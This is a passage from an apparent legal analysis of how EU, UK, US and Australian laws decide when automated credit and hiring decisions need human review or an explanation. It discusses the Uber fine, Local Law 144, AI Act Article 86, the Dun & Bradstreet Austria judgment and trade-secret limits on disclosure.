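The case does little to settle how much human review is enough. The Dutch regulator relied on the "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber disputes the decision, and Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes the company as saying that its policies include human reviews. It is harder to decide whether an officer who clicks to approve an automated decision has reviewed it enough. The Dutch regulator consulted in 2025 on what meaningful human intervention requires, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated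 driver blocking* (2026).

The size of the fine does affect whether the bank gains by paying an officer to click. With a fine of €1 million, the scheme was worthwhile unless a court was at least 24% likely to reject it. The GDPR allows fines for breaches of Article 22 of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. At €20 million, the break-even chance falls to 1.2%. A regulator would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a bank that had at least employed reviewers, and enforcement can be slow, as the drivers who complained in 2020 waited six years for a decision. Even so, a cautious bank would no longer see the click as a cheap way to avoid the duty.

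In February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its own version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which let firms make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, except where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include giving the person information about the decision. Parliament also wrote the rule against token reviewers into the statute by counting a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. UK courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit, so a British bank whose officers read the files can argue more strongly than a German bank that the duty does not cover its decisions.

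Ministers can also make regulations stating that a particular kind of involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Like any guidance on a vague term, these regulations would also show a bank how little involvement is enough to meet the test.

A deeper difficulty is that human involvement works better as a test for a ban on unattended decisions than for a duty to explain. A firm that hires a competent reviewer fulfils the purpose of the ban. Suppose, however, that the loan officer reads the whole file, thinks about it for twenty minutes and gives the score heavy but not decisive weight. A human has now made the decision, but neither the officer nor the applicant knows why the model arrived at 14%. The applicant needs an explanation of the score almost as much as before, yet the bank may no longer have a duty to give one.

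### How much the output counted

Some laws omit the word "solely" and instead apply based on how much a system's output influenced the decision. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer using such a tool must have it audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law requires employers to disclose facts about the tool, but not to explain why they rejected a candidate. Researchers have checked what employers did in response.

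Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by giving the tool's score and a manager's rating equal weight.

Equal weights need not mean equal influence. Suppose an employer computes

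total = 0.5 × (software score) + 0.5 × (manager's rating)

and the two marks are statistically independent. Across candidates, the software's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while the manager rates nearly everyone alike, with a standard deviation of 2. The software then contributes 0.25 × 400 = 100 to the variance of the total and the manager contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1. About 99% of the variation between candidates comes from the software, which has no more weight than the manager. A bank could use the same arrangement with a loan officer's "character rating", and nobody would need to have designed it as a dodge. Busy managers often give everyone similar marks.

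*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports on 155 student investigators who searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker might. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Each of the others may have used no such tool, decided that its tool did not substantially assist its decisions, or broken the law. An outsider cannot tell which, because an employer that considers itself outside the law does not have to say so. A missing audit is therefore not evidence of either compliance or breach, which is what the title refers to.

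A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests some of the silence was unlawful. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in about two years, and when the auditors placed test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

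Neither study measures how many employers lawfully avoided the duty. The Comptroller's cases are only potential breaches, and the student investigators could not see how employers made decisions. Together, though, the studies show how a trigger that is generous to employers can weaken a law even if nobody devises a scheme to avoid it. Every employer has a plausible reason for having published nothing, which makes it hard for candidates to know when to complain and for inspectors to know where to look. Fines are between $500 and $1,500 per violation, so an employer unsure whether the duty applies also has little reason to assume that it does.

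California's privacy regulator has put most of its effort into defining what the human reviewer must do. Its rules on automated decisions, which Rijo dates to July 2025, apply from 1 January 2027 and cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A firm is exempt only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the regulator dropped that wording. The rules therefore don't cover a firm whose reviewer meets the three conditions, even if the output is what persuades her.

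This definition works mainly by making it expensive to avoid the duty to explain. Suppose the bank refuses 100,000 people a year, and a proper review takes ten minutes of an officer's time at €36 an hour. Each review costs €6, so the total is €600,000, twice the €300,000 the bank would spend on explanations. Clicking "confirm" cost only €60,000. A bank that follows the definition honestly will usually find it cheaper to explain, and one that pretends to review will leave computer logs of how many seconds each file was open. Many real Californian banks may not need to explain or review, because the underlying privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial-privacy law already covers.

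Colorado has changed its coverage test and its duties together. Its 2024 AI act regulated "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump cited the act as an example of excessive state regulation. An AI developer sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on the developer's side, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) recounts. The state repealed the act in May, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

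According to a summary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, the new Colorado statute covers technology that processes personal data and produces outputs, such as scores or rankings, that firms use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. In ordinary English, a score can materially influence a decision that a person makes carefully. The loan officer's twenty minutes of thought would therefore not release the bank from the duty, though they might under the GDPR and probably would in California. The bank could still argue that the score's influence was not material, particularly if it records several other reasons for each refusal.

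Australia's wording covers still more decisions. From 10 December 2026, its amended Privacy Act applies where a computer program makes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related to" making it, if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The program does not have to be AI. But the organisation only has to describe, in its privacy policy, the kinds of decisions it makes this way and the kinds of information it uses. The refused applicant could learn from the policy that the bank uses software to assess loans, but nothing about her own score.

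Three versions of the same loan refusal illustrate the differences. In the first, the officer clicks "confirm" without reading the file. In the second, she reads the file and treats the score as one important factor. In the third, the score only determines which files she reads first. Courts have settled few of these questions, so most of the entries below are interpretations of the statutory text. New York's entries apply its hiring test to a loan by analogy, and California's ignore the exemption for financial data.

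| Trigger | Clicks "confirm" | Weighs the score with the file | Score only orders the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | covered | covered if she draws strongly on the score | probably not covered |
| UK, "no meaningful human involvement" | covered | probably not covered | not covered |
| New York City, "substantially assist or replace" | covered | covered if the score has the most weight | probably not covered |
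| California, "substantially" replaces | covered | not covered | not covered |
| Colorado, "materially influence" | covered | probably covered | doubtful |
| Australia, "substantially and directly related" | covered | covered | arguable |

All six triggers cover decisions where an officer only clicks to confirm the system's output, which was the easiest way to avoid a duty that applied literally to "solely" automated decisions. They differ on whether they cover decisions where the officer weighs the score. Those decisions may become the most common kind in lending, because banks that take the rules on human review seriously will have officers weigh the score.

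### What the system is for

The AI Act classifies a system as *high-risk* according to its intended purpose, before anyone has used it. How a particular decision was made is mostly irrelevant. Annex III lists the purposes in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and one listed purpose is evaluating people's creditworthiness. High-risk status brings safety and documentation duties, and Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to people affected by decisions based on most Annex III systems.

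The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission reads these provisions, but neither the draft nor the final version will bind courts. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

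On the Commission's reading, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether that purpose is on the list. The credit model is high-risk however closely the loan officer reviews its output. A provider also cannot avoid the classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess modules that jointly influence a decision as one system. In the loan case, this test is much harder to avoid than the "solely" test.

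A provider whose system is on the list has one formal exemption. Article 6(3) lets the provider itself conclude that the system is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare material for an assessment. The Commission says that providers must read these conditions narrowly and that a system that materially influences the outcome of a decision should not be exempt.

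This exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal aspects such as finances or behaviour. Those systems are always high-risk. The bank's model estimates from an applicant's records whether she will repay, which is clearly profiling, so its provider can't use Article 6(3).

The exemption matters more for a bank that replaces its score with a language model that summarises each application and leaves the judgement to the officer. The Commission gives a similar example from healthcare benefits, where a system that summarises medical reports is exempt because the case handler must still review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If the system recommended an outcome, it would not be exempt. But a summary that opens with two missed payments and heavy debt can influence an officer much as a recommendation would,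 and an officer with forty files a day may read nothing else. The provider has to classify the product before selling it, when it cannot know what the officers will read. Such a summary arguably amounts to profiling, though that might depend on whether it lists the facts or ranks them.

Providers can also try to show that a product was never on the list. Several of the Commission's examples are close to the loan case:

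- A system that assesses companies is outside the list, even when it checks the finances of an owner who backs the company's loan.
- A system whose main purpose is detecting fraud is outside, even if the bank later uses its output to judge creditworthiness.
- A system used only for "special" loans, such as travel loans, is outside, though a model that handles both travel loans and ordinary ones is inside.
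- A system that only sets prices is outside, even if it relies on data from a credit assessment, unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness.

The last of these affects the offer at 60% interest, which a bank could leave to a model that only sets interest rates. On the Commission's account of pricing, that model seems to fall outside the list. However, the Commission also says that a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and an interest rate that rises with the risk of default is a number that ranks applicants by creditworthiness. The bank could argue that the duty doesn't apply, but a court could well treat the rate as a credit score.

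The fraud example looks more useful to a bank. Forging payslips is different from being unable to repay a loan, but a tool that looks for "anomalous" applications will flag many people whose finances are merely unusual. If the bank then counts the flag against them, part of its credit decision comes from a system that the duty to explain doesn't cover. The provider would have to show that fraud detection was the tool's main purpose. A regulator who examined what the model had learned might disagree, but would first need a reason to examine it.

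What the duty covers depends largely on how the provider describes its product, because the Act defines the intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission would not accept a line in the terms of service excluding credit decisions if the provider's marketing promotes them. It also warns that a firm that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. A bank that scored applicants with a general-purpose chatbot could take on those duties. Under Article 25, the original provider would normally have to help the bank with documents and technical access. If the provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, it would not have to help, and the bank would be responsible for a model it could not inspect.

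Unlike Local Law 144, the AI Act makes some claims of exemption visible. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must record its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this requirement but shortened the entry. It removed the list of countries where the provider offers the system and, more importantly, the short summary of why the provider considers it not to be high-risk. The entry must still name the condition that the provider relies on, and authorities can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and refused applicants can't. Only providers using Article 6(3) have to register, so the database doesn't cover those who claim that their product was never on the list, such as the maker of the fraud tool.

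### When the duty starts

The July amendment also postponed the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the high-risk standards.

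Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, so on paper the right to an explanation already exists. But it covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the legislature postponed the rules that make a system high-risk until December 2027. Article 86 therefore probably covers no decisions before then. An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring in plain words, but this argument is weak because Article 6 determines which listed systems are high-risk, and it exempts some of them. The amending regulation does not address the point, so a court may have to. Meanwhile, a refused applicant in the EU has to rely on the GDPR and argue about "solely" and "draws strongly".

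Some systems may stay outside the Act long after 2027. Under Article 111, if a high-risk system is already on the market at the starting date, the Act applies to the firms that supply or use it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, the relevant date is when the provider first sold that type and model. A software company that sells a credit model to one bank in November 2027 could therefore keep selling identical copies for years, and on the wording of Article 111 none of the banks using them would have to give explanations under Article 86. But public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030, however old the system is.

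This exemption is meant to spare firms from rebuilding products that were lawful when they bought them. But it also gives providers an incentive to rush products to market and then leave them unchanged. Postponing the start by sixteen months gave providers more time to do this.

However, a credit model that is left alone makes worse predictions as prices, jobs and borrowers' habits change. Providers usually retrain the model on recent loans, which changes the weights but may leave the network's layout and inputs unchanged. The amendment does not specify whether retraining is a significant change in design. If it is, most credit models will come under the Act within a few years of the starting date. Otherwise, a provider could keep an exempt model up to date indefinitely, and the right to an explanation would depend on the date of the software's first sale.

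### The case for covering less

The European Commission gives a reasonable defence of narrow coverage in its draft. It classes only a limited set of uses as high-risk so that most AI systems, even in sensitive areas such as lending and employment, avoid burdens out of proportion to the harm they could do. Its examples of harmless tools include software that turns scanned documents into text, spots duplicate attachments, translates an application or returns an incomplete form. All of these play some part in a decision, so a duty covering any AI output used in the process would apply to them.

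As an illustration with invented figures, a bank might receive 500,000 applications a year and run ten such tools on each. If it costs 20 cents each time a tool is used to keep records good enough to explain later what the tool did, the bank will spend €1 million a year documenting tools that almost never change an outcome. Applicants would not gain much either, because describing the scanner, the translator and the duplicate checker in a refusal letter would make the sentence about missed payments harder to find.

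There are errors in the other direction, too. If a scanner misreads an applicant's monthly income of €3,100 as €1,300, she can be refused a loan, and she would want to know about the mistake. Regulation B already handles this, because a letter giving the principal reasons would list low income among them, and she could see that something had gone wrong. The letter would not include tools that made no difference to the outcome. The worry about trivial tools is therefore mainly a reason to limit what letters to individuals must contain, and only a weak reason to limit which decisions require them.

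The worry is much stronger for duties that attach to the system itself, such as testing and technical documentation. The provider bears those costs for every product, even if no one is ever refused a loan, so it would make little sense to impose them on a duplicate checker. However, the AI Act uses the same classification for these duties and for the right in Article 86. Its legislators kept the high-risk category small because high-risk status is expensive, and the Article 86 right is limited to that category even though it would cost far less per system. The GDPR has a similar problem, since a condition written for a ban also determines who must receive information.

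A legislature could write a separate, wider condition for the explanation duty alone. Firms would then have a second definition to learn and possibly dispute, which is a real burden for a small lender. Colorado has unintentionally come close to testing the idea. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, notes that the new statute dropped the 2024 act's impact assessments, risk-assessment programmes and duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but kept notices and disclosures after an adverse outcome. The firm thinks the statute still applies broadly to AI used in consequential decisions. There was less reason to keep the coverage narrow once the expensive duties had been removed.

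## What must be said and what may be withheld

Suppose the refused applicant meets her country's coverage test, and the bank accepts that it owes her an explanation. The least it could send is an *empty notice*, a letter that is true and matches the words of the duty but contains nothing she could use to contest the refusal or plan her next application. Whether this would satisfy the law depends on how the law describes the explanation.

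### Four wordings and their empty notices

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. "Logic" could mean the general method or how the system reached one person's result. A bank that prefers the first reading could send every applicant the same paragraph about how credit scoring works.

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider owes a duty to the deployer, so the applicant receives nothing directly. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The software company could tell the bank that the output is a probability of default and that higher numbers are worse. The bank could then interpret a score of 14% without knowing why the applicant received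 it. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps to explain its output. A provider whose model has no such capabilities could claim it has nothing to describe.

Article 86 entitles the applicant to clear and meaningful explanations from the bank of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, *Article 86*). That phrase refers to the decision, not the score. If the bank refuses everyone who scores above 10%, it could argue that the main element of its decision was that her 14% score exceeded the limit.

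American law is the most concrete of the four. Regulation B requires a creditor to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and the creditor may not simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank therefore has to cite the missed payments and the debt behind the 14%, though it can still try to describe them vaguely.

| Wording | Empty notice in the loan case | What stands in its way |
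|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "logic involved" | "Our system compares you with past borrowers and gives each factor appropriate weight." | a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice |
| AI Act, Article 13 | To the bank: "The output is a probability of default. Higher is riskier." | perhaps the word "sufficiently" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "An AI system estimated your risk. The estimate was above our limit." | the word "meaningful", if courts read it as they do in the GDPR |
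| Regulation B, "specific" reasons | "Credit history." | the word "specific", and an applicant or regulator willing to enforce it |

### Ticking the nearest box

Regulation B's sample forms let a lender tick reasons from a list that was written with traditional credit data in mind. Suppose the software company starts feeding bank-account records into the model, and the model lowers an applicant's score for frequent late-night purchases. The form doesn't list that reason, so the lender ticks the closest one.

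The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed this problem in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), covered creditors whose algorithms are so complex that they cannot easily identify the reasons for a refusal. The bureau concluded that these creditors must still give specific reasons and that a model's opacity is no defence. A law firm's commentary in the National Law Review advised creditors to understand and supply their algorithms' reasoning to avoid becoming the next enforcement target.

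The CFPB issued the second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), in 2023 and officially published it the next year. It bars creditors using AI from relying on the checklist if the listed reasons do not specifically and accurately reflect why they turned the applicant down. The bank would have to write "late-night purchases" on the letter, even if that prompted calls from applicants.

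The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, by the count of the consumer-law organisation NCLC (2025). NCLC has explained to lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

The withdrawal did not change the credit statute or Regulation B. An appendix to the regulation already warns creditors that ticking the closest box is not enough if that box does not give the factor they used. The legal position is therefore much the same, and applicants can still sue. But the federal regulator is probably less likely to challenge a bank that ticks the closest box, and a refused applicant is badly placed to challenge the bank herself because she does not know what counted against her in the model.

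### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives the fullest judicial account of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to give her no more than she already had, which was a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not work out from this how the agency had arrived at the score. It found that the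 agency had broken the GDPR, either by not explaining the logic or at least by not justifying its failure to do so.

That ruling was final, but CK got nothing from it. The job of enforcing it fell to Vienna's city council, which decided that the agency had complied, even though the agency had provided no further information since the ruling. CK went back to court, this time to Vienna's administrative court, and the judges appointed an expert to establish what the agency would have to hand over. The expert's list had four items:

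- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her address and date of birth
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation against other cases. There was reason to check because the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, but according to the assessment sent to the phone company, she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

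The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The Court relied largely on the purpose of the right, which is to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows. They cannot do so properly without first understanding the reasons. The ruling comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, because the word "actually" meant that the agency had to explain the assessment that led to the refusal and account for any difference between that result and the favourable one it had given CK.

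But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a firm does not comply merely by communicating a complex mathematical formula, or by describing every step of the computation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A scoring formula with 400 coefficients would be accurate and complete, but almost no applicant could use it. The three-term formula in the loan case, by contrast, could be explained to most people in a sentence or two. The Court also held that a system's complexity does not relieve a firm of the duty, so a bank cannot reply that its model is too complicated to explain.

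An adequate explanation must let the person understand which of her data the firm used and how. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept an account of how much the result would have changed with different data. The bank could write, "With no missed payments, your estimated risk would have been 8% and we would have approved the loan." The applicant could check that against her records and would know what to do before applying again. "We give each factor appropriate weight" would fail because it doesn't identify her data or explain how they affected the outcome.

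The judgment gives CK less help in checking whether the explanation is true. The Court did not give her an automatic right to the list of other people's scores, which may contain their personal data. If a firm objects to disclosing such material, an authority or court examines it and decides how much she may see. She is entitled to an accurate account of what happened, but she may have to rely on the authority or court to confirm that she received one.

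### Enforcement so far

Authorities were already fining banks for boilerplate explanations before the judgment. MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach* describes a Berlin bank that refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit record, then gave him only general information about its scoring procedure when he asked why. The bank was Deutsche Kreditbank, and Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, records a fine of €300,000 in May 2023. In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for much the same conduct. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the company had rejected card applications automatically and answered questions about the logic with standard text.

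Fines of this size may not persuade a bank to comply. The bank in the earlier example would spend €300,000 a year on proper explanations, so boilerplate would be cheaper unless the chance of a Hamburg-sized fine in a given year were above 61%. A regulator may fine a bank more the second time, and the GDPR allows far larger penalties, but a bank that looked only at these two cases might take the risk.

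On 19 November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA had not adequately explained a score of 85.96% to a woman whose loan application later failed. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the agency had not explained which factors and weights produced the score. According to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, the court held that abstract or general information was not enough and required the data protection commissioner of Hesse to act against SCHUFA, but left the choice of measure to the commissioner. In Austria, the data protection authority found that a company had breached both Article 22 and the duties to inform by calculating and passing on a "RiskIndicator" about a man without explaining its logic, according to the decision published by the campaign group noyb (2025).

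SCHUFA also plans to make the score itself simpler and more transparent, as Logan describes in *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*. The company had faced criticism for years, so the court cases may not be the reason for the change. Still, a firm that must explain thousands of scores saves money on each explanation if its model is easy to explain, and its customers probably gain more from a simpler model than from a better letter about a complicated one.

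Higher courts have been strict about who can claim an explanation. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court repeated that a person needs an actual automated decision with significant effects, not just the possibility of one (VwGH, 2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in October 2026 on four claims against SCHUFA. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the test is whether a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score. The court set aside the earlier rulings, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that judges in Dresden must hear all four cases again. The German press disagreed about who had won. In Nicolas's headline the court sided with the data collectors, while in *Schufa-Score vor Gericht* it strengthened consumers.

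Both descriptions are defensible. The court confirmed that some people can demand details of how their score was calculated, but it made that claim depend on how heavily the company relied on the score. A refused customer seldom knows this and may be unable to prove it, so she may need some explanation from the company before she can claim one from the agency.

### Who decides what is secret

Dun & Bradstreet's defence was secrecy. Austria's data protection act supported it by excluding access, as a rule, wherever access would compromise a trade secret of the firm or a third party. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a country cannot decide in advance the result of a balancing exercise that depends on the individual case.

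A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant sees. The Court added that this balancing should not leave her without any information. In effect, the judgment means that a firm can no longer apply this exemption on its own and needs the authority or a court to grant it.

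The outsider can also apply the definition in the EU's trade secrets directive. Information qualifies only if people in the field do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Every lender knows that missed payments predict default, so the bank could hardly claim that fact as a secret. It could more plausibly claim the exact weight it gives each missed payment, three percentage points.

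The judgment leaves open when the firm has to hand the material over. If it must do so whenever it withholds something, claiming secrecy becomes a nuisance and firms will do it sparingly. If it can wait for a complaint, most claims will go unexamined. Suppose 1,000 applicants ask the bank for an explanation, the bank pleads trade secrets every time, and 2% complain. An official would look at 20 of the claims, and the other 980 applicants would get whatever the bank chose to send. Even a weak claim can also delay disclosure. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, which judges in Vienna then had to apply.

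### When secrecy is reasonable

Some of the information firms want to withhold deserves protection. Suppose the software company spent years developing its formula, and the bank's refusal letters contain each applicant's data and exact score. A competitor could work out the whole formula from three letters. One applicant has two missed payments, debt equal to 30% of her income and a score of 14. Another has three missed payments, the same debt and a score of 17, so each missed payment adds 3 points. The third has two missed payments, debt of 50% and a score of 16, so 20 more percentage points of debt add 2 points, or 0.1 each. Subtracting the points for missed payments and debt from any of the scores leaves the constant, 5.

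Reconstructing a formula that adds up *n* weighted inputs generally takes about *n* + 1 suitable letters. A neural network would take vastly more, so the interpretable models that explainability law tends to favour are also the easiest to copy. They are also the easiest to build from scratch, which limits the value of keeping them secret. A letter that describes only what would have changed the outcome reveals much less than one that gives the exact score, and it helps the applicant at least as much.

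Firms also worry that people will game a model they understand. Whether this justifies secrecy depends on the factor. An applicant who learns that missed payments count against her can improve her score only by paying on time, which makes her a better borrower. But models also pick up correlations with no obvious causal explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) mentions a finding that dog ownership is correlated with lower creditworthiness. If a bank disclosed that it used dog ownership, dog owners would stop mentioning their dogs and the factor would stop being useful. Secrecy is therefore most useful for the factors that are easiest to fake, which are often the ones an applicant has most reason to question.

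Fraud checks are the clearest case for withholding something. A bank that explained exactly how it spots forged payslips would help forgers avoid detection. It could keep its method secret and still tell an applicant that it was unable to verify her income documents, which is enough for an honest applicant to send better ones.

All of these reasons for secrecy are stronger against disclosure to the public than against disclosure to an official. Under the GDPR, the staff of data protection authorities owe a duty of professional secrecy during and after their employment, so a firm can show them a formula without revealing it to competitors. Sending them disputed material does little harm to a firm whose claim is genuine, and it helps expose claims that are not. A bank that cannot explain its own model may prefer claiming a trade secret to admitting this, and an official who asks to see the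 secret will find out whether there is one. This requires officials who can read a credit model, and funding to employ enough of them.

### Exceptions in the AI Act

Article 86 ends with two exceptions. One of them, paragraph 3, applies the right only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation. Some commentators have wondered what the new right adds. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc raises this question and concludes that the right can still be useful.

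Article 86 should mainly apply to decisions in which a person was genuinely involved. If the loan officer only clicks "confirm", the GDPR right applies and the applicant can rely on *Dun & Bradstreet*. If the officer weighs the score against the rest of the file, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 can apply instead once the high-risk rules do. The bank would then have to explain "the main elements of the decision", a phrase no court has interpreted. A bank that adds real human review could therefore move from wording that rules out an empty notice to wording that might allow one.

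BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the two provisions should mean the same. Both use the word "meaningful", and the Court reasoned from what a person needs to exercise her other rights, which is just as relevant under the AI Act. The argument is good, but it comes from a campaigning organisation, not a court. BEUC warns that without guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". It also wants deployers who think they owe no explanation to give reasons for refusing within a short, fixed time. That would at least let the applicant see which exception the bank was relying on.

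Paragraph 2 has a drafting problem. It removes the right for "the use of AI systems for which exceptions from, or restrictions to," the duty follow from EU or national law. Suppose a country passes a law that lets banks keep their fraud checks secret. A bank could then argue that its credit system is one for which a restriction exists, so the whole right disappears, not just the part about fraud. A court would probably reject this as absurd. But paragraph 3 contains the words "only to the extent" and paragraph 2 does not, and the bank would argue that the drafters left them out on purpose.

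It is also unclear whether a country could use paragraph 2 to bring back a blanket rule on trade secrets like Austria's. Any exception must comply with EU law, but the Court objected to the Austrian rule under the GDPR, which has its own article on restrictions. Under that article, a restriction must respect the essence of people's rights and be necessary and proportionate, and the law that imposes it must specify its scope and safeguards against abuse. Legislatures can restrict the right for purposes such as national security and fighting crime, but they must generally tell people that they have done so. Article 86 doesn't list any such conditions or purposes.

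Security also explains an exemption in the first paragraph of Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right does not cover systems meant as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Publishing how such a system works could help an attacker. But the exemption covers every system in the category, even when the explanation would be harmless. A household that lost its heating in a shortage could not demand to be told even that its district had lower priority than the one with the hospital.

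### When the supplier has the information

A bank might also leave something out of its letter because it never knew it. None of the duties to individuals described above excuses this. Under the GDPR, a system's complexity does not release the firm from its duty. Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty on the deployer and does not limit it to what the deployer has been able to learn. The CFPB took the same position in a 2022 circular, which it has since withdrawn.

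It is sensible to put the duty to explain on the bank, because the bank chose the model and can refuse to buy one that does not come with reasons. A large bank can write that requirement into the contract, but a credit union that rejects 200 credit applications a year will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Article 13 gives the credit union little to bargain with, since the provider must describe explanatory features only "where applicable".

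The bank is in a worse position if it scores applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, because it then takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot company is no longer the provider of that system, though Article 25(2) normally requires it to help the bank. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, specified that this help includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It also made a breach of this duty punishable by fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

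The paragraph ends with an exemption, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The original provider does not have to cooperate or hand over the documentation if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 Act already had a version of this exemption, and the amendment made it explicit that it covers cooperation as well as documents. A provider can therefore avoid the duty with one clear sentence in its terms of use.

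The exemption exists for a fair reason. Without it, any customer could misuse a product and then demand the supplier's technical files, and a company that never wanted to be in the credit business would have to support that use. If banks take the sentence as a warning and buy a proper credit model instead, applicants lose nothing. But some banks may carry on regardless. Under this wording, a supplier keeps the exemption even if it learns that its product is scoring borrowers and continues to collect the subscription. The bank would still owe the applicant a full explanation but would have no right under this paragraph to the information it needed to write one.

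The exemption is also clumsily drafted. It cancels all of "this paragraph", including the sentence that stops the original provider from being treated as a provider. Read literally, a company that forbids high-risk uses might remain responsible when its system is put to one. The legislature cannot have meant this, but a bank facing a fine might argue it.

The bank has a better argument under paragraph 4, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or component for it. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs. The exemption in paragraph 2 does not mention paragraph 4, so the bank, as the new provider, could ask the chatbot company for an agreement even though the company has no duty to cooperate under paragraph 2. The company would reply that it never agreed to supply a high-risk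 system and that the exemption would be pointless if the bank could get round it. The Act does not settle which is right.

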